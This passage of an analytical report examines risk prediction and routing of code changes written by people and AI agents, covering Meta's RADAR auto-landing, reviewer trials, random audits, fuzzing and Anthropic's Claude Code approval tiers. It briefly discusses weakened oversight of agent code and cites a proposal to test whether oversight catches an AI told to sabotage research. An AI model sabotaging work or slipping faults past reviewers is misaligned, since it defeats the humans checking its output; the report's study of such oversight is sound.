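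Experience was an ambiguous signal of risk even for human developers. *An Empirical Study on Developer Related Factors Characterizing Fix-Inducing Commits* found that, in the projects it covered, more experienced developers made the bug-inducing changes and also the more complex ones. Experience may therefore have partly indicated that a task was difficult. It no longer indicates this if a company gives the same agent every kind of task.

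Inputs based on author history have a similar problem. One standard input counts the developers who have worked on a file. If 20 people use the same agent under their own names, the file appears to have 20 authors, although one model wrote all the code. An author's record of past faults can also mislead, because an agent's account stays the same when a new model replaces the old one.

Losing these inputs may not reduce accuracy much. Kurup and colleagues cite tests in which the neural network DeepJIT reached 85% to 90% of its full performance using inputs from the code alone. They also cite earlier work in which size and complexity were the strongest predictors, while experience added complementary information.

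Accuracy would suffer more if the relationship between a change's size and its risk shifted, since Morita, Kashiwa and colleagues (2024) note that most of these models' predictive power comes from size. At Meta, the average human-landed change roughly doubled in length within a year. If a company flags the 10% of changes with the highest predicted risk, large agent changes could fill that group and push out smaller human changes that are just as risky as before.

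The link between size and faults may also have shifted. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) ran automatic code checkers on more than 500,000 functions written by people and by three language models. The models' functions were on average 6.75 lines shorter and had simpler structure, but they had about 5,000 more samples flagged for security problems than human code in Python and 18,000 more in Java. For other defects, the models had about 4,000 fewer flagged samples in Python but 22,000 more in Java.

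A predictor that treats short, simple code as safe could therefore underestimate the risk of AI-written code. This evidence is indirect, because the study compared single functions generated from short descriptions, not agents' changes to existing projects, and relied on code-checker warnings, which are not confirmed faults. Longer AI-written functions may still be riskier than shorter ones.

The wording of descriptions changes too. A hurried developer may write "fix retry" and leave the test plan blank, while an agent can write a full description and test plan for every change, good or bad. A predictor that treats a sparse description as a warning sign would lose that signal. Wording can also cause errors directly, as the "Co-authored-by" line did in Rahman and colleagues' keyword search.

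None of the studies described so far trains a predictor on human changes and then measures how well it finds harmful agent changes. A company could run this test on its own records by training a predictor on changes from before it adopted agents, scoring human and agent changes from the same later months, and comparing the AUC and calibration for the two groups. Including the later human changes would separate the effect of agents from the accuracy the predictor loses over time anyway.

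### Labels that arrive after the model has gone

Labels also stop being useful sooner when agents write the code. If a company waits 90 days for each label and switches its agent to a new model every 60 days, each label arrives after the model that wrote the change has been replaced.

| Model | Writes code on days | Its labels arrive on days |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0–60 | 90–150 |
| B | 60–120 | 150–210 |
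| C | 120–180 | 210–270 |

Labels are never available for changes written by the current model. On day 130, when model C is writing the code, the newest labels are for changes that model A wrote on day 40. On day 170, the newest labels are for model B's changes. Retraining every night would not help, because the labels for the current model's changes do not exist yet.

Some faults appear within days, but using only those early labels creates a bias. Thirty days after model C starts, its labelled changes are all harmful, because no change has yet waited long enough to count as harmless. A predictor trained on them could rate everything model C writes as dangerous. To avoid this, a team can compare models over equal periods, for example by the share of each model's changes that engineers reverted within 14 days. This comparison is available while the model is still in use, but it covers only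 faults that appear quickly.

A separate record for each model version would show whether an upgrade made things worse. Task types also need separate records, since an agent may be reliable at updating documentation and poor at changing payment code. Meta, for example, keeps a 60-day record for each task type, as a later section describes.

However, small groups contain few harmful examples. If agents land 10,000 changes in two months and 1% are harmful, there are 100 harmful changes to learn from. Splitting these among five models and ten task types leaves an average of two per group, far too few to train a predictor.

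A more practical approach is to train one predictor on all the data and correct its scores for each group. Suppose the scores predict 50 harmful changes from a new model, but 100 turn up. If harm is rare and harmful changes still tend to score higher than harmless ones, roughly doubling that model's scores would restore calibration. This correction needs far fewer labels than training a new predictor, but it cannot fix the ranking if harmful changes no longer score higher. Until enough labels arrive, a team can give a new model's changes more oversight than it would normally give changes with the same scores.

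### How routing spoils its own training data

Sending risky changes to closer review also distorts the labels, because changes that authors repair after review are recorded as harmless. The next predictor then learns to rate similar changes as safe.

The invented company from the cost example shows how large the effect can be. Its predictor flags 1,000 of 10,000 changes, and these contain 60 of the 100 harmful ones. The other 9,000 land without review.

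| Harmful changes stopped by review | Recorded harm rate, flagged changes | Recorded harm rate, other changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 0.44% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 0.44% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 0.44% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 0.44% |

Without review, the flagged changes would be about 14 times as likely to do harm as the others. If review stops 95% of the harmful ones, the flagged changes will look safer than the rest in the company's records, and a predictor trained on those records would rate them as less risky. If the company then trusted that predictor, it would stop reviewing its riskiest changes, and the faults would return.

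The company can avoid part of this problem by labelling the version of each change that the author submitted, not the version that landed. If a reviewer finds a serious fault, the submitted version counts as harmful even though it harmed nobody. The team has to save that version and record which review comments concerned real faults rather than style.

That solution creates a bias in the other direction. Reviewers and extra tests find faults in flagged changes within days, while faults in other changes stay hidden until something breaks. The flagged kinds of change therefore collect harmful labels quickly and the others seem clean, so the labels appear to confirm the predictions. The early labels used by Song and colleagues and by Tian and colleagues could have the same bias, because both methods concentrate checking on changes selected as risky.

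### Random audits and how many a team needs

A random audit removes this bias because the score doesn't affect which changes people review. The team picks a random sample of changes, including some that would otherwise land automatically, and gives each a full human review. Reviewers should not see the score, or they may read low-scoring changes less carefully.

Suppose the company audits 5% of its 9,000 unflagged changes, or 450. On average, the sample contains two of the 40 harmful changes, and reviewers who catch half will find one. Each audited change represents 20 unflagged ones, so finding one harmful change implies 20 that reviewers would catch, or 40 after allowing for those they would miss. The estimate is correct on average, but reviewers could easily find none or three in a single sample. Because each audited change represents 20, the company can also give it 20 times the usual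 weight when retraining its predictor.

Audits also produce labels within days, so they can describe the model now writing the code. The difficulty is the number needed to show that harmful changes are rare. If a share *p* of changes have a fault that reviewers would detect, the chance of finding none in *n* audits is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

If a team audits 3,000 random changes and finds no faults, it can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 0.1%. If it finds one fault, it needs about 4,700 audits in total to support the same claim, and if it finds two, about 6,300.

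These figures assume that reviewers catch every fault. If they catch only half, 3,000 clean audits show that the true rate is below 0.2%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 6,000. Stricter limits quickly become impractical. Even with perfect reviewers, a team would need 7,800 clean audits to show that a group of changes is at least as safe as the safest half of changes at Meta, of which one in 2,600 caused an incident. For payment code with a break-even risk of one in 5,000, the team would need 15,000.

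At $100 each, 3,000 audits of the invented company's unflagged changes would cost $300,000. About 13 of the audited changes would be harmful, and the audits would also stop about seven of these, preventing roughly $133,000 in losses. The net cost of about $167,000 is a third of the $500,000 that routing saved.

The result applies only to the model and the kinds of change that the team audited. At 50 audits a day, the team would reach 3,000 on day 60, just as the next model arrived. It could audit 200 a day and finish in 15 days, or accept a looser limit, such as 1%, which takes about 300 clean audits. A limit of 1% may be enough for documentation or internal tools, where a mistake does little harm. For payment code, 1% is 50 times the break-even risk, so a new model's payment changes would still need human review.

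## Trials of the added oversight: expert review, testing and sign-off

Flagging a harmful change prevents harm only if the extra oversight then stops the change. The cost examples are based on the assumption that review stops half of the harmful changes it covers (*d* = 0.5). Researchers have tested predictors on hundreds of thousands of past changes but have run very few trials of the oversight that follows a flag.

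### Meta's trials of an extra expert reviewer

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes the largest of these trials, which Meta ran. It covered 15,794 changes that scored in the riskiest 5% over five weeks, excluding changes to configuration. Meta randomly assigned 7,813 of them to a new workflow and left the other 7,981 in ordinary review.

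In the new workflow, the review tool added a reviewer who had recently worked on the same files and with the same author. If the author tried to land the change without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer, the tool showed a warning. The author could bypass it by giving a reason, such as an urgent fix for an ongoing incident. Authors could also clear the flag by adding a way to quickly switch off the new code after it landed.

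| Measure | Difference under the new workflow |
|---|---|
| Changes abandoned | +13.09% |
| Changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Long comments (200 characters or more) | +9% |
| All comments | +6.18% |
| Number of people commenting | +5.63% |
| Versions of each change | +4.89% |
| Reviewers' years at the company | +2.21% |
| Reviewers' active reading time | +0.97% |
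| Time from submission to landing | +0.45% |
| Rejections | No measurable difference (*p* = 0.44) |

These are relative differences. If authors normally abandoned 10% of such changes, for example, they would have abandoned 11.3% under the new workflow.

Authors withdrew more changes, although reviewers did not reject measurably more. Paraspatki and colleagues suggest that reviewers' comments persuaded authors to abandon risky changes. Some authors may instead have dropped harmless changes to avoid the extra step. Nobody can tell which explanation is right, because abandoned changes never run in production.

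The workflow added very little time but also very little reading. Reviewers wrote 6% more comments while spending only 1% longer looking at the code. The trial tested the extra reviewer and the landing warning together, so its results don't show which of them made the difference.

Meta did not measure incidents. The lower final scores come from the predictor, and a later section discusses whether a lower score means less risk. Incidents are also rare, which makes a reduction hard to detect. In Abreu and colleagues' earlier test, 0.88% of the changes in the top 5% caused an incident. At that rate, each half of the trial would have contained about 70 incidents, probably enough to detect a fall of 40% or more. Detecting a fall of 10% reliably would require about 340,000 flagged changes, or about two years at the trial's pace.

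Extra reviews could be worth their cost even if they reduced incidents by too little for this trial to detect. If each extra review cost $100 and each incident cost $100,000, the reviews would cover their cost by preventing about 11% of the incidents among flagged changes.

Meta's engineers complained that the extra reviewer often lacked the right background. The existing recommender predicted who would respond to a change in any way, which tends to favour people who are available. Paraspatki and colleagues trained a new one to favour people who had paid attention to the author's earlier changes and had experience with the files. They then compared the two recommenders in a second randomised trial, which ran for two weeks and covered 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%.

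The reviewers chosen by the new recommender made 9.94% more comments and approved 7.77% more changes, but the total number of comments, the final risk scores and the time to landing did not change measurably. The new reviewers seem to have taken over part of the discussion without clearly adding to it. Active reading time rose by 10.79%, which is more encouraging, but it was one of twelve measures and had a *p*-value of 0.04, so the rise could be due to chance. Meta now uses the new recommender for all changes in the riskiest 5%.

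### Flags without a required response

An older study suggests that flagging risky code may have no effect on its own. Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, deployed a tool across Google that flagged risky files, and found no identifiable change in developers' behaviour. Meta's workflow also named someone to review the change and interrupted the author at landing. This may explain the different results, although the tools differ in other ways, such as Meta's flagging individual changes rather than files.

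Neither result shows how many faults reviewers catch. Yu and colleagues measured this in a controlled experiment in which 48 programmers each reviewed three small changes to a Java library. Twenty-six programmers also saw the record of each change's author, files and functions, such as the number of past bugs in each file. The other 22 saw only the changes.

Programmers who saw the record found 30% of the known defects on average, compared with 12% for the others. Half of those who saw it (13 of 26) found at least one defect, compared with 5 of the 22 others. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), but the evidence is fragile. The researchers had calculated that they needed 106 participants, but only 90 finished. They then excluded 42 for reasons such as skipping tasks or taking an unusually long or short time, which left 48.

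The record also did not help much with difficult defects. Three of the five sets of changes included mistakes in handling hexadecimal or octal numbers, and only 4 of the 16 people given those sets found any known defect.

The experiment showed reviewers historical facts about files rather than a risk score. Yu and colleagues had considered showing JITLine's predictions, but 51% of its flags were wrong on one project and 70% on another. Facts about a file's past can help a reviewer decide where to look, which a single risk score for the whole change can't do.

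These detection rates are well below the 50% assumed in the cost example. If review stopped 30% of harmful changes, reviewing the riskiest 10% of changes would save the invented company $260,000 instead of $500,000. If it stopped 12%, the saving would be $44,000. A company's own experts may do better, since the programmers in the experiment did not know the library, but the company should not assume that they catch half.

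### Letting the score decide how much to test

Automated testing suits a weak predictor better than human review does, because a false alarm wastes machine time instead of a person's attention. Boyter (2015) quotes one of the Google study's authors, who thought automated uses were probably the most promising for bug prediction. The author gave the example of starting with the tests most likely to fail, so that developers learn of failures sooner. Teams could also use a change's risk score to decide whether to run a quick set of tests or the full set.

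Kato and colleagues used a score to decide how much extra fuzzing a project should get after a day of changes. Their system works in three steps:

1. OSS-Fuzz runs its usual daily session and records which lines of code it executed.
2. A model estimates whether that day's changes introduced a vulnerability. Its inputs describe the changes and how much of the code the fuzzer reached.
3. If the model's score is at least 0.5, the system schedules extra sessions, each as long as the project's normal daily one.

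The researchers tested this on 15 C and C++ projects. Developers had introduced a known vulnerability on 2.28% of the 15,210 days studied. The best model flagged 66% of those days, but only 6% of its flags were correct. The most informative input was the share of new or modified lines that the fuzzer had executed. Adding this and other coverage figures raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.74. Part of the gain may be misleading, because OSS-Fuzz found 16% of the vulnerabilities on the day they appeared, and the coverage figures for those days may reflect the discovery.

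Kato and colleagues then simulated five ways to choose the number of extra sessions for each flagged day. The table shows three of them.

| Rule for extra sessions | Vulnerabilities found, of 968 | Total extra sessions | Sessions per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the number of modified lines | 121 | 11,084 | 91.60 |
| Median number needed in other projects | 209 | 35,925 | 171.89 |
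| Random number within the middle half of past cases | 278 | 188,985 | 679.80 |

Kato and colleagues call the first rule the most cost-efficient because it needs the fewest fuzzing sessions per vulnerability found. But it also misses the most vulnerabilities of the three, so the choice depends partly on how much more fuzzing a team would accept to find others. Switching to the median rule finds 88 more for 24,841 extra sessions, or about 282 sessions each. If a session lasts ten minutes, the default in one common set-up, that is 47 hours of fuzzing per additional vulnerability. Most companies would probably accept this to find a serious security hole. Switching from the median rule to the random rule takes about 370 hours per additional vulnerability, which is harder to justify for minor ones.

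The simulation has two important limits. It counted a vulnerability as found if the number of extra sessions was at least the number of days OSS-Fuzz had taken to find it, but real fuzzing depends more on luck. All the rules also used the same flags, so the results compare different amounts of fuzzing on flagged days. They do not show that extra sessions are more useful on flagged days than on days picked at random.

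Other work gives some support for using risk to direct fuzzing. Kato and colleagues cite SyzRisk, a fuzzer that concentrates on risky changes to the Linux kernel. It improved the time to expose bugs by 61% compared with Syzkaller, a widely used kernel fuzzer.

Tian and colleagues' system uses predictions to choose which changes to test, then uses the test results to update the predictor. They argue that a fixed score threshold is a poor way to choose because the predictor's accuracy varies over time, so their system also learns when to rely on the predictor. In their comparisons with three earlier methods, the larger the reduction in tests, the smaller the gain in recall. These results come from replaying past changes, not from a live trial.

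Extra tests cannot replace a reviewer for every kind of fault. Fuzzing mainly finds crashes and memory errors, and Kato and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method would work for other faults, such as faulty access control. If an agent's edit made the online shop charge a customer twice, nothing would crash. A test would catch the error only if someone had written down that a retry must not create a second charge.

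### How closely people read agent changes

A sign-off rule can stop faults only if the person who signs examines the change, and most changes made by AI agents in open-source projects have no record that anyone examined them.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent changes in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review of any kind for 61.4% of them. Only AI tools had reviewed another 22.7%, and people had helped review the remaining 15.9%. In total, 84% therefore had no recorded human review, much more than the 61.4% that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite.

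In projects with both agent and human changes in the sample, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent changes and 30.8% of human ones. In the remaining projects, they took part in reviewing only about 10% of agent changes. Whether people help review a change therefore seems to depend more on the project's habits than on whether an agent wrote it.

The content of human comments did differ between agent and human changes. In the projects with both, 26% of human comments on agent changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on human changes. Such instructions are useful, but they do not show that the person has read the rest of the code.

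These counts can both understate and overstate human review. Duma and colleagues treated a change as unreviewed if someone approved it without commenting, and they counted a comment that said only "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review. Results also depend heavily on which projects and agents a study includes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of the same AIDev collection have reached opposite conclusions about review effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), for example, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewing AI-generated code took people 11.8% more rounds than reviewing human-written code.

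### Volume and fatigue

Reviewers have much more code to read than they did two years ago. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

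Reviewers may still be working as much as before. If they wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would fall to 35% of its earlier level without any drop in total effort. But each line would get about a third as much attention, and that matters more than total effort for finding faults.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double the number of changes they merged. When the company reached that goal ten months later, each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, and a larger share of reviews were approvals without comment.

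Yet the company's revert rate and its number of fixes after merging both stayed flat. This is the best evidence that lighter review may do little damage. Reviewers may have been skimming changes that were safe anyway, or automated review may have caught what they missed. It may also have been too early to see any harm, since the company approached its target only in April 2026, when the study ended, and faults often go unnoticed for eight months or more.

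Fatigue could further weaken review as reviewers get used to agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent changes. The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

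In the same projects, approval of agent changes rose while approval of human changes fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Smaller changes do not explain the rise either, because the typical size of agent changes stayed about the same.

The researchers think habituation best explains the pattern. They argue that people who had good reason to trust agents would approve more changes but inspect them as closely as before, so a drop in comments suggests less inspection. That argument is weak, because the number of comments also depends on how many faults the code has. If agents improved during those seven months, careful reviewers would also have approved more and commented less. *Habituation at the Gate* acknowledges that it has no measure of the quality of the agents' code.

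The median time before a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes time a change spent in a queue, so it does not measure reading time.

Using AI tools for more of the reviewing has not clearly made the volume of reviews easier to handle. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty with that volume than those who did not. This may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

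*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that 45% of agent changes reviewed only by AI tools were merged, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. It also found that the AI reviewers often made comments nobody could act on. But merge rates do not show which kind of reviewer caught more faults, and projects may send different changes to each.

### Does a required signature find more faults?

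None of these studies compares changes that needed a signature with similar changes that did not. Requiring a signature may help because people may check more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the result. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions made more effort to verify them and were less likely to rely on automation uncritically.

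Making someone accountable for a change helps only if they have the time and knowledge to check it. Suppose the owner of the shop's payment service has an hour a day for approvals. She can spend 12 minutes on each change if there are five to sign, but only 72 seconds if there are 50, and her signature will then mostly record who gets the blame. Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", a term Bodkin and colleagues also cite, because the person is accountable for a system that they cannot understand or control.

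A signature that only assigns responsibility can still be useful. After a failure, the company knows whom to ask, and some regulated code needs a named approver. But when the company calculates *d*, it should not count such a signature as a check that stops faults. Routing can help by keeping the number of required signatures small enough for the signers to read each change.

How a company manages its reviewers may also affect how many faults they catch. *Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers, so that nobody handles too many agent changes, and having someone else check the work of any reviewer who approves many in a row. Nobody has tested whether either measure catches more faults.

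Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly through comprehension audits, in which independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain, without help from AI, how it works and how it could fail. They designed the audits for companies that develop the most advanced AI models, and no company has yet tried them. A simpler version could test whether people understand the code changes they sign off on. If signers could not explain a quarter of the changes they had approved, checking nine approvals at random would have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one such change.

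A reviewer can understand a change and still miss the fault in it, so a company also needs to measure how often reviewers catch faults. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal for developers to test whether their oversight would catch an AI system told to sabotage their research. A software team could similarly plant known faults in agent changes that it has blocked from reaching production. If reviewers caught 30 out of 100, the team could estimate that they catch between about 21% and 40% of faults of that kind. The team could repeat the test every few months with equally difficult faults. If reviewers had started approving more changes, the results would show whether they had become less careful or the agents had improved.

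## Routing systems in use and what their records show

Meta already lands many changes without waiting for a human reviewer. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), uses the Diff Risk Score as one of its checks. A change must pass every check that applies to it, and goes to a person if it fails any. Adams and colleagues describe the system and what happened to the 535,290 changes it reviewed.

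### How RADAR handles a change

RADAR first sorts changes by author, which can be a person, Meta's coding agent RACER, or a codemod. RACER works from runbooks, each of which is a stored prompt for one type of task, such as removing unused code or fixing broken tests. A codemod is a program that makes the same kind of edit in many places. Some codemods follow fixed rules, while others have a language model write each edit.

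| Source | Language model reviews each change | Usual score threshold | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule codemod | No | None | Meta approves the codemod in advance |
| AI codemod | Yes | Safest 20% | Meta approves its configuration in advance |
| RACER runbook on an approved list | Yes | Safest 50% | Clean 60-day record, daily cap |
| Other RACER runbook | Yes | Safest 20% | Clean 60-day record, daily cap |
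| Person | Yes | Safest 5% | Author has a suitable role and a team on call |

Human changes face the strictest threshold, possibly because a runbook builds up a record by repeating one narrow task, while a person's changes vary more. Adams and colleagues do not explain the choice. A human change that passes can land immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. A second, stricter set of checks determines whether that later review can be skipped.

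Suppose RACER is using an approved runbook for removing unused code, and it deletes a 40-line function from a photo-upload service. The change goes through six steps:

1. **Record.** Over the past 60 days, the runbook must have caused no incidents and had few reverts and few rejections by reviewers. It also needs a minimum number of landed changes. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that edit sensitive code.
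2. **Daily cap.** The runbook must not have used up its allowance for the day, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes.
3. **Exclusions.** The change must not touch open-source code, code that needs additional reviews or code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. An edit to payment retries, like the one in the online shop example, might well stop here.
4. **Score.** The deletion must score among the safest 50% of changes.
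5. **Language-model review.** A model reads the code and looks for safe kinds of edit, such as removing dead code or adding tests, and for warning signs, such as logic errors or security holes. It must find no warning signs and be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe.
6. **Delayed landing.** The change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it, and then lands.

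The 60-day record is much stronger evidence for a runbook that makes many changes than for one that makes few. By the formula used earlier for random audits, a runbook with no incidents in *n* changes probably has an incident rate below 3/*n*. At 2,000 changes a day, *n* is 120,000 and the limit is one in 40,000. At ten a day, *n* is 600 and the limit is one in 200, about three times Meta's average rate in 2023. The record is also kept for each runbook, not each model, so when Meta gives RACER a new model, the record still reflects the old one for a while.

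The language-model reviewer can catch faults that the score misses, but Adams and colleagues do not report how often it approves faulty changes. A stated confidence of 8 out of 10 doesn't mean the model is right 80% of the time.

Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds. One, which Adams and colleagues call OrgA, relaxed its threshold for agent and codemod changes so much that the score effectively stopped blocking any, and relied on the language-model reviewer instead. Adams and colleagues also report thresholds of 50% and 20% for OrgA, so its policy may have changed during the rollout.

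### Results from half a million changes

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes, up to 25,000 a day, and landed 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted the landed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and the landed changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Both differences are statistically significant.

These results partly fill the gap left by Meta's older records, which cover only changes that people had already reviewed. But low rates are to be expected from a system that selects safe changes. In the earlier test of Meta's language model, the half of changes it ranked safest caused about an eighth as many incidents as the other half (35 compared with 270), so selection by score could account for much of the difference. The rest could come from the exclusions, the narrow tasks, the automated tests or the language-model reviewer, and the published results do not separate these.

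The comparison also does not show what was lost by skipping human review, which a random audit of the changes RADAR approves could measure. As a partial substitute, Adams and colleagues report that experts examined every incident, and a footnote appears to mean that these experts thought a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is encouraging, because faults usually look easier to spot once the outcome is known, but the paper does not explain how the experts decided or give the number of incidents.

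It does not give the incident rates either. In Meta's 2023 test data, about one change in 590 caused an incident. If that rate still applied outside RADAR, the rate for changes RADAR reviewed would be a fiftieth of it, about one in 30,000, or 18 incidents in total. Having people review the 331,720 landed changes at $100 each would have cost $33m. Reviews that stopped half of those 18 incidents would have saved money only if the average incident cost more than about $3.7m. On these assumptions, automatic landing would probably be worthwhile even if the number of incidents were several times higher.

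RADAR's rates may look better than they are because Adams and colleagues divide by the number of changes reviewed, which is 1.6 times the number landed. A change that never lands cannot cause an incident. If all the reverts and incidents came from changes that RADAR landed, and the rates for other changes are per landed change, then RADAR's revert rate per landed change would be about 54% of the rate for other changes, not 33%, and its incident rate would be about 1/31, not 1/50. The counts may instead include changes that RADAR passed to people, who then landed them, in which case the rates do not describe automatic landing alone.

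The results may also be weak evidence about coding agents. RACER was landing about 3,000 changes a week, about 2% of what RADAR could review at its peak rate, so most of the changes RADAR reviewed probably came from other sources, including people and codemods. A fixed-rule codemod that makes the same approved edit thousands of times could lower the overall incident rate considerably, but Adams and colleagues do not report results by source.

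During the rollout, Meta relaxed a score threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The approval rate afterwards was 60.31%, but Adams and colleagues give no earlier rate, so the new threshold's effect on approvals is unknown. They report that safety did not get worse, but their revert and incident rates combine the periods before and after the change. Suppose RADAR had reviewed 400,000 changes under the old threshold, with 4 incidents, and 135,290 under the new one, with 14. The incident rate would have risen tenfold, but the combined total would still be 18 incidents in 535,290 changes.

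The time savings are also hard to interpret. Adams and colleagues report that the median time to close a change was "over 330%" lower than for human-reviewed changes, but a 100% reduction would bring it to zero. If they mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the reduction was about 77%. The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower. Simple changes tend to close faster under any system, and Adams and colleagues do not publish the full model behind their comparison.

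The RADAR paper acknowledges many of the following limits. Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and RADAR's rules and models and the mix of changes shifted during the rollout. Incident records leave out faults that engineers fixed without declaring an incident, and some changes counted as human-written may contain AI-written code. The results come from changes of low or medium complexity, at a company that tests heavily and releases new code in stages.

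Even so, the record shows that a large company can land hundreds of thousands of carefully selected changes without waiting for reviewers, and have far fewer incidents among them than among its other changes. This is good evidence for automatic landing on narrow, repetitive tasks with a clean history. It doesn't support landing every change outside the riskiest 10%, because RADAR sends many of those changes to people.

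### Letting safer changes through code freezes

Meta first used risk scores to decide which changes could land during code freezes. A wrong score did less harm there because people had already reviewed the changes, and most of the changes Meta held back could land later.

*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) compares risk scores for code changes with the experts' lists of risky code that Meta used before. On past data, the lists would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of the changes that caused incidents. A logistic regression that scored each change would have caught 60.8% while holding back the same number.

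The first major trial was a three-day freeze in July 2023, when Meta was still scoring files instead of changes. The model held back 26% of changes, but authors landed about a third of these by giving a reason Meta had approved in advance. Another 1% of all changes went to someone with authority to grant an exception, who approved about a quarter of them. This left 17% of changes that had to wait. Meta had no incidents despite record traffic, but three days is too short to show much.

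The winter freeze of 2023 lasted longer and used scores for individual changes. Meta held back 16% of changes, and authors landed about a third of those by giving a reason. 42% more changes landed than in the previous winter, with 52% fewer incidents. Incidents per landed change therefore fell by about 66% (0.48/1.42 = 0.34).

The risk score probably cannot explain all of that fall. In the historical test, the model caught 60.8% of harmful changes by holding back 27.3% of all changes, so it should catch no more than that by holding back 16%. Even if none of the held-back changes had landed and there had been no freeze the year before, the score would have cut incidents per landed change by at most 53% (1 − 0.392/0.84 = 0.53). The actual effect was probably smaller, because some held-back changes did land and Meta had also run a freeze the previous winter. Better testing, a different mix of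 work or luck may account for the rest.

A freeze can also postpone harm instead of preventing it. Mockus and colleagues explain that weekend freezes mainly delay incidents until engineers are back at work. If Meta holds a faulty change until January and it then causes an incident, the figures for the freeze do not include that incident. Engineers may repair some of the held changes before release, but the study does not report how many.

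Meta set its cut-offs by scoring three to six months of past changes and choosing the score that would hold back the desired share of them. This makes the workload predictable, but it does not limit the risk. If all changes became twice as risky and Meta recalculated the cut-off, the same share would still land.

Developers who used the scores asked for explanations of high scores, and asked Meta not to hold back changes that edited only comments. In the model, more reviewers and better test coverage predicted higher risk, probably because engineers take more care with code they already consider dangerous. Meta looked for other inputs that predicted risk equally well, because it did not want to suggest that developers could make a change safer by testing it less.

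Meta later reported that it had landed more than 10,000 changes during a major partner event in 2024 that a freeze would previously have blocked. It described the effect on production as minimal but did not report the number of incidents.

### Anthropic's approval levels for Claude Code

Anthropic uses routing for Claude Code. Claude writes about 90% of the program's code, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt). Several agents search each change for bugs, others vote on whether the findings are real, and a separate review looks for security problems. A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two people. Some parts of the codebase always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists billing and the automatic updater among them.

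Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share that engineers reverted fell by more than 40%. If merged changes had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The team aims to reduce the time people spend on review without raising the rates of reverts and incidents, since a rise would mean people were spending the saved time on repairs.

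This record is more relevant to agent-written code than RADAR's, but it covers only four months and has no comparison group. Better models, better tests or easier tasks could also have lowered the revert rate. Engineers may have had less time to find faults in the September changes.

Anthropic has quickly changed its position on whether Claude may approve code changes. In March 2026, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced the company's review tool and said it would not approve changes because "that's still a human call". A newer product, described in Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, lets a company write a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of its code and where Claude may approve them.

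If Claude both writes and reviews a change, it may miss the same fault twice. The developer paddo examined 51 cases in which another company's model reviewed a change after Claude had. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug, such as a refund that the program counted twice after a timeout. The evidence is rough because one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, some bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review, and Claude itself judged which findings were real.

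RADAR could have the same weakness. Adams and colleagues do not name the models behind RACER and the language-model reviewer. If the two models are closely related, the review is a less independent check than it appears from the list of steps.

According to paddo, Anthropic also adds every incident to a test set for its reviewer and rejects any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model that does not improve the test result. This shows whether the reviewer would now catch faults that got through before, although new faults may look different.

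### Salesforce keeps people on every change

Salesforce uses risk to direct reviewers' attention within a change, not to decide which changes people review. Appajodu and Boyapati's *Scaling Code Reviews* reports that the company's code volume rose by about 30% and that changes regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Reviewers spent no more time on the largest changes than before, and sometimes less. Appajodu and Boyapati took this as a sign that reviewers were no longer examining those changes properly.

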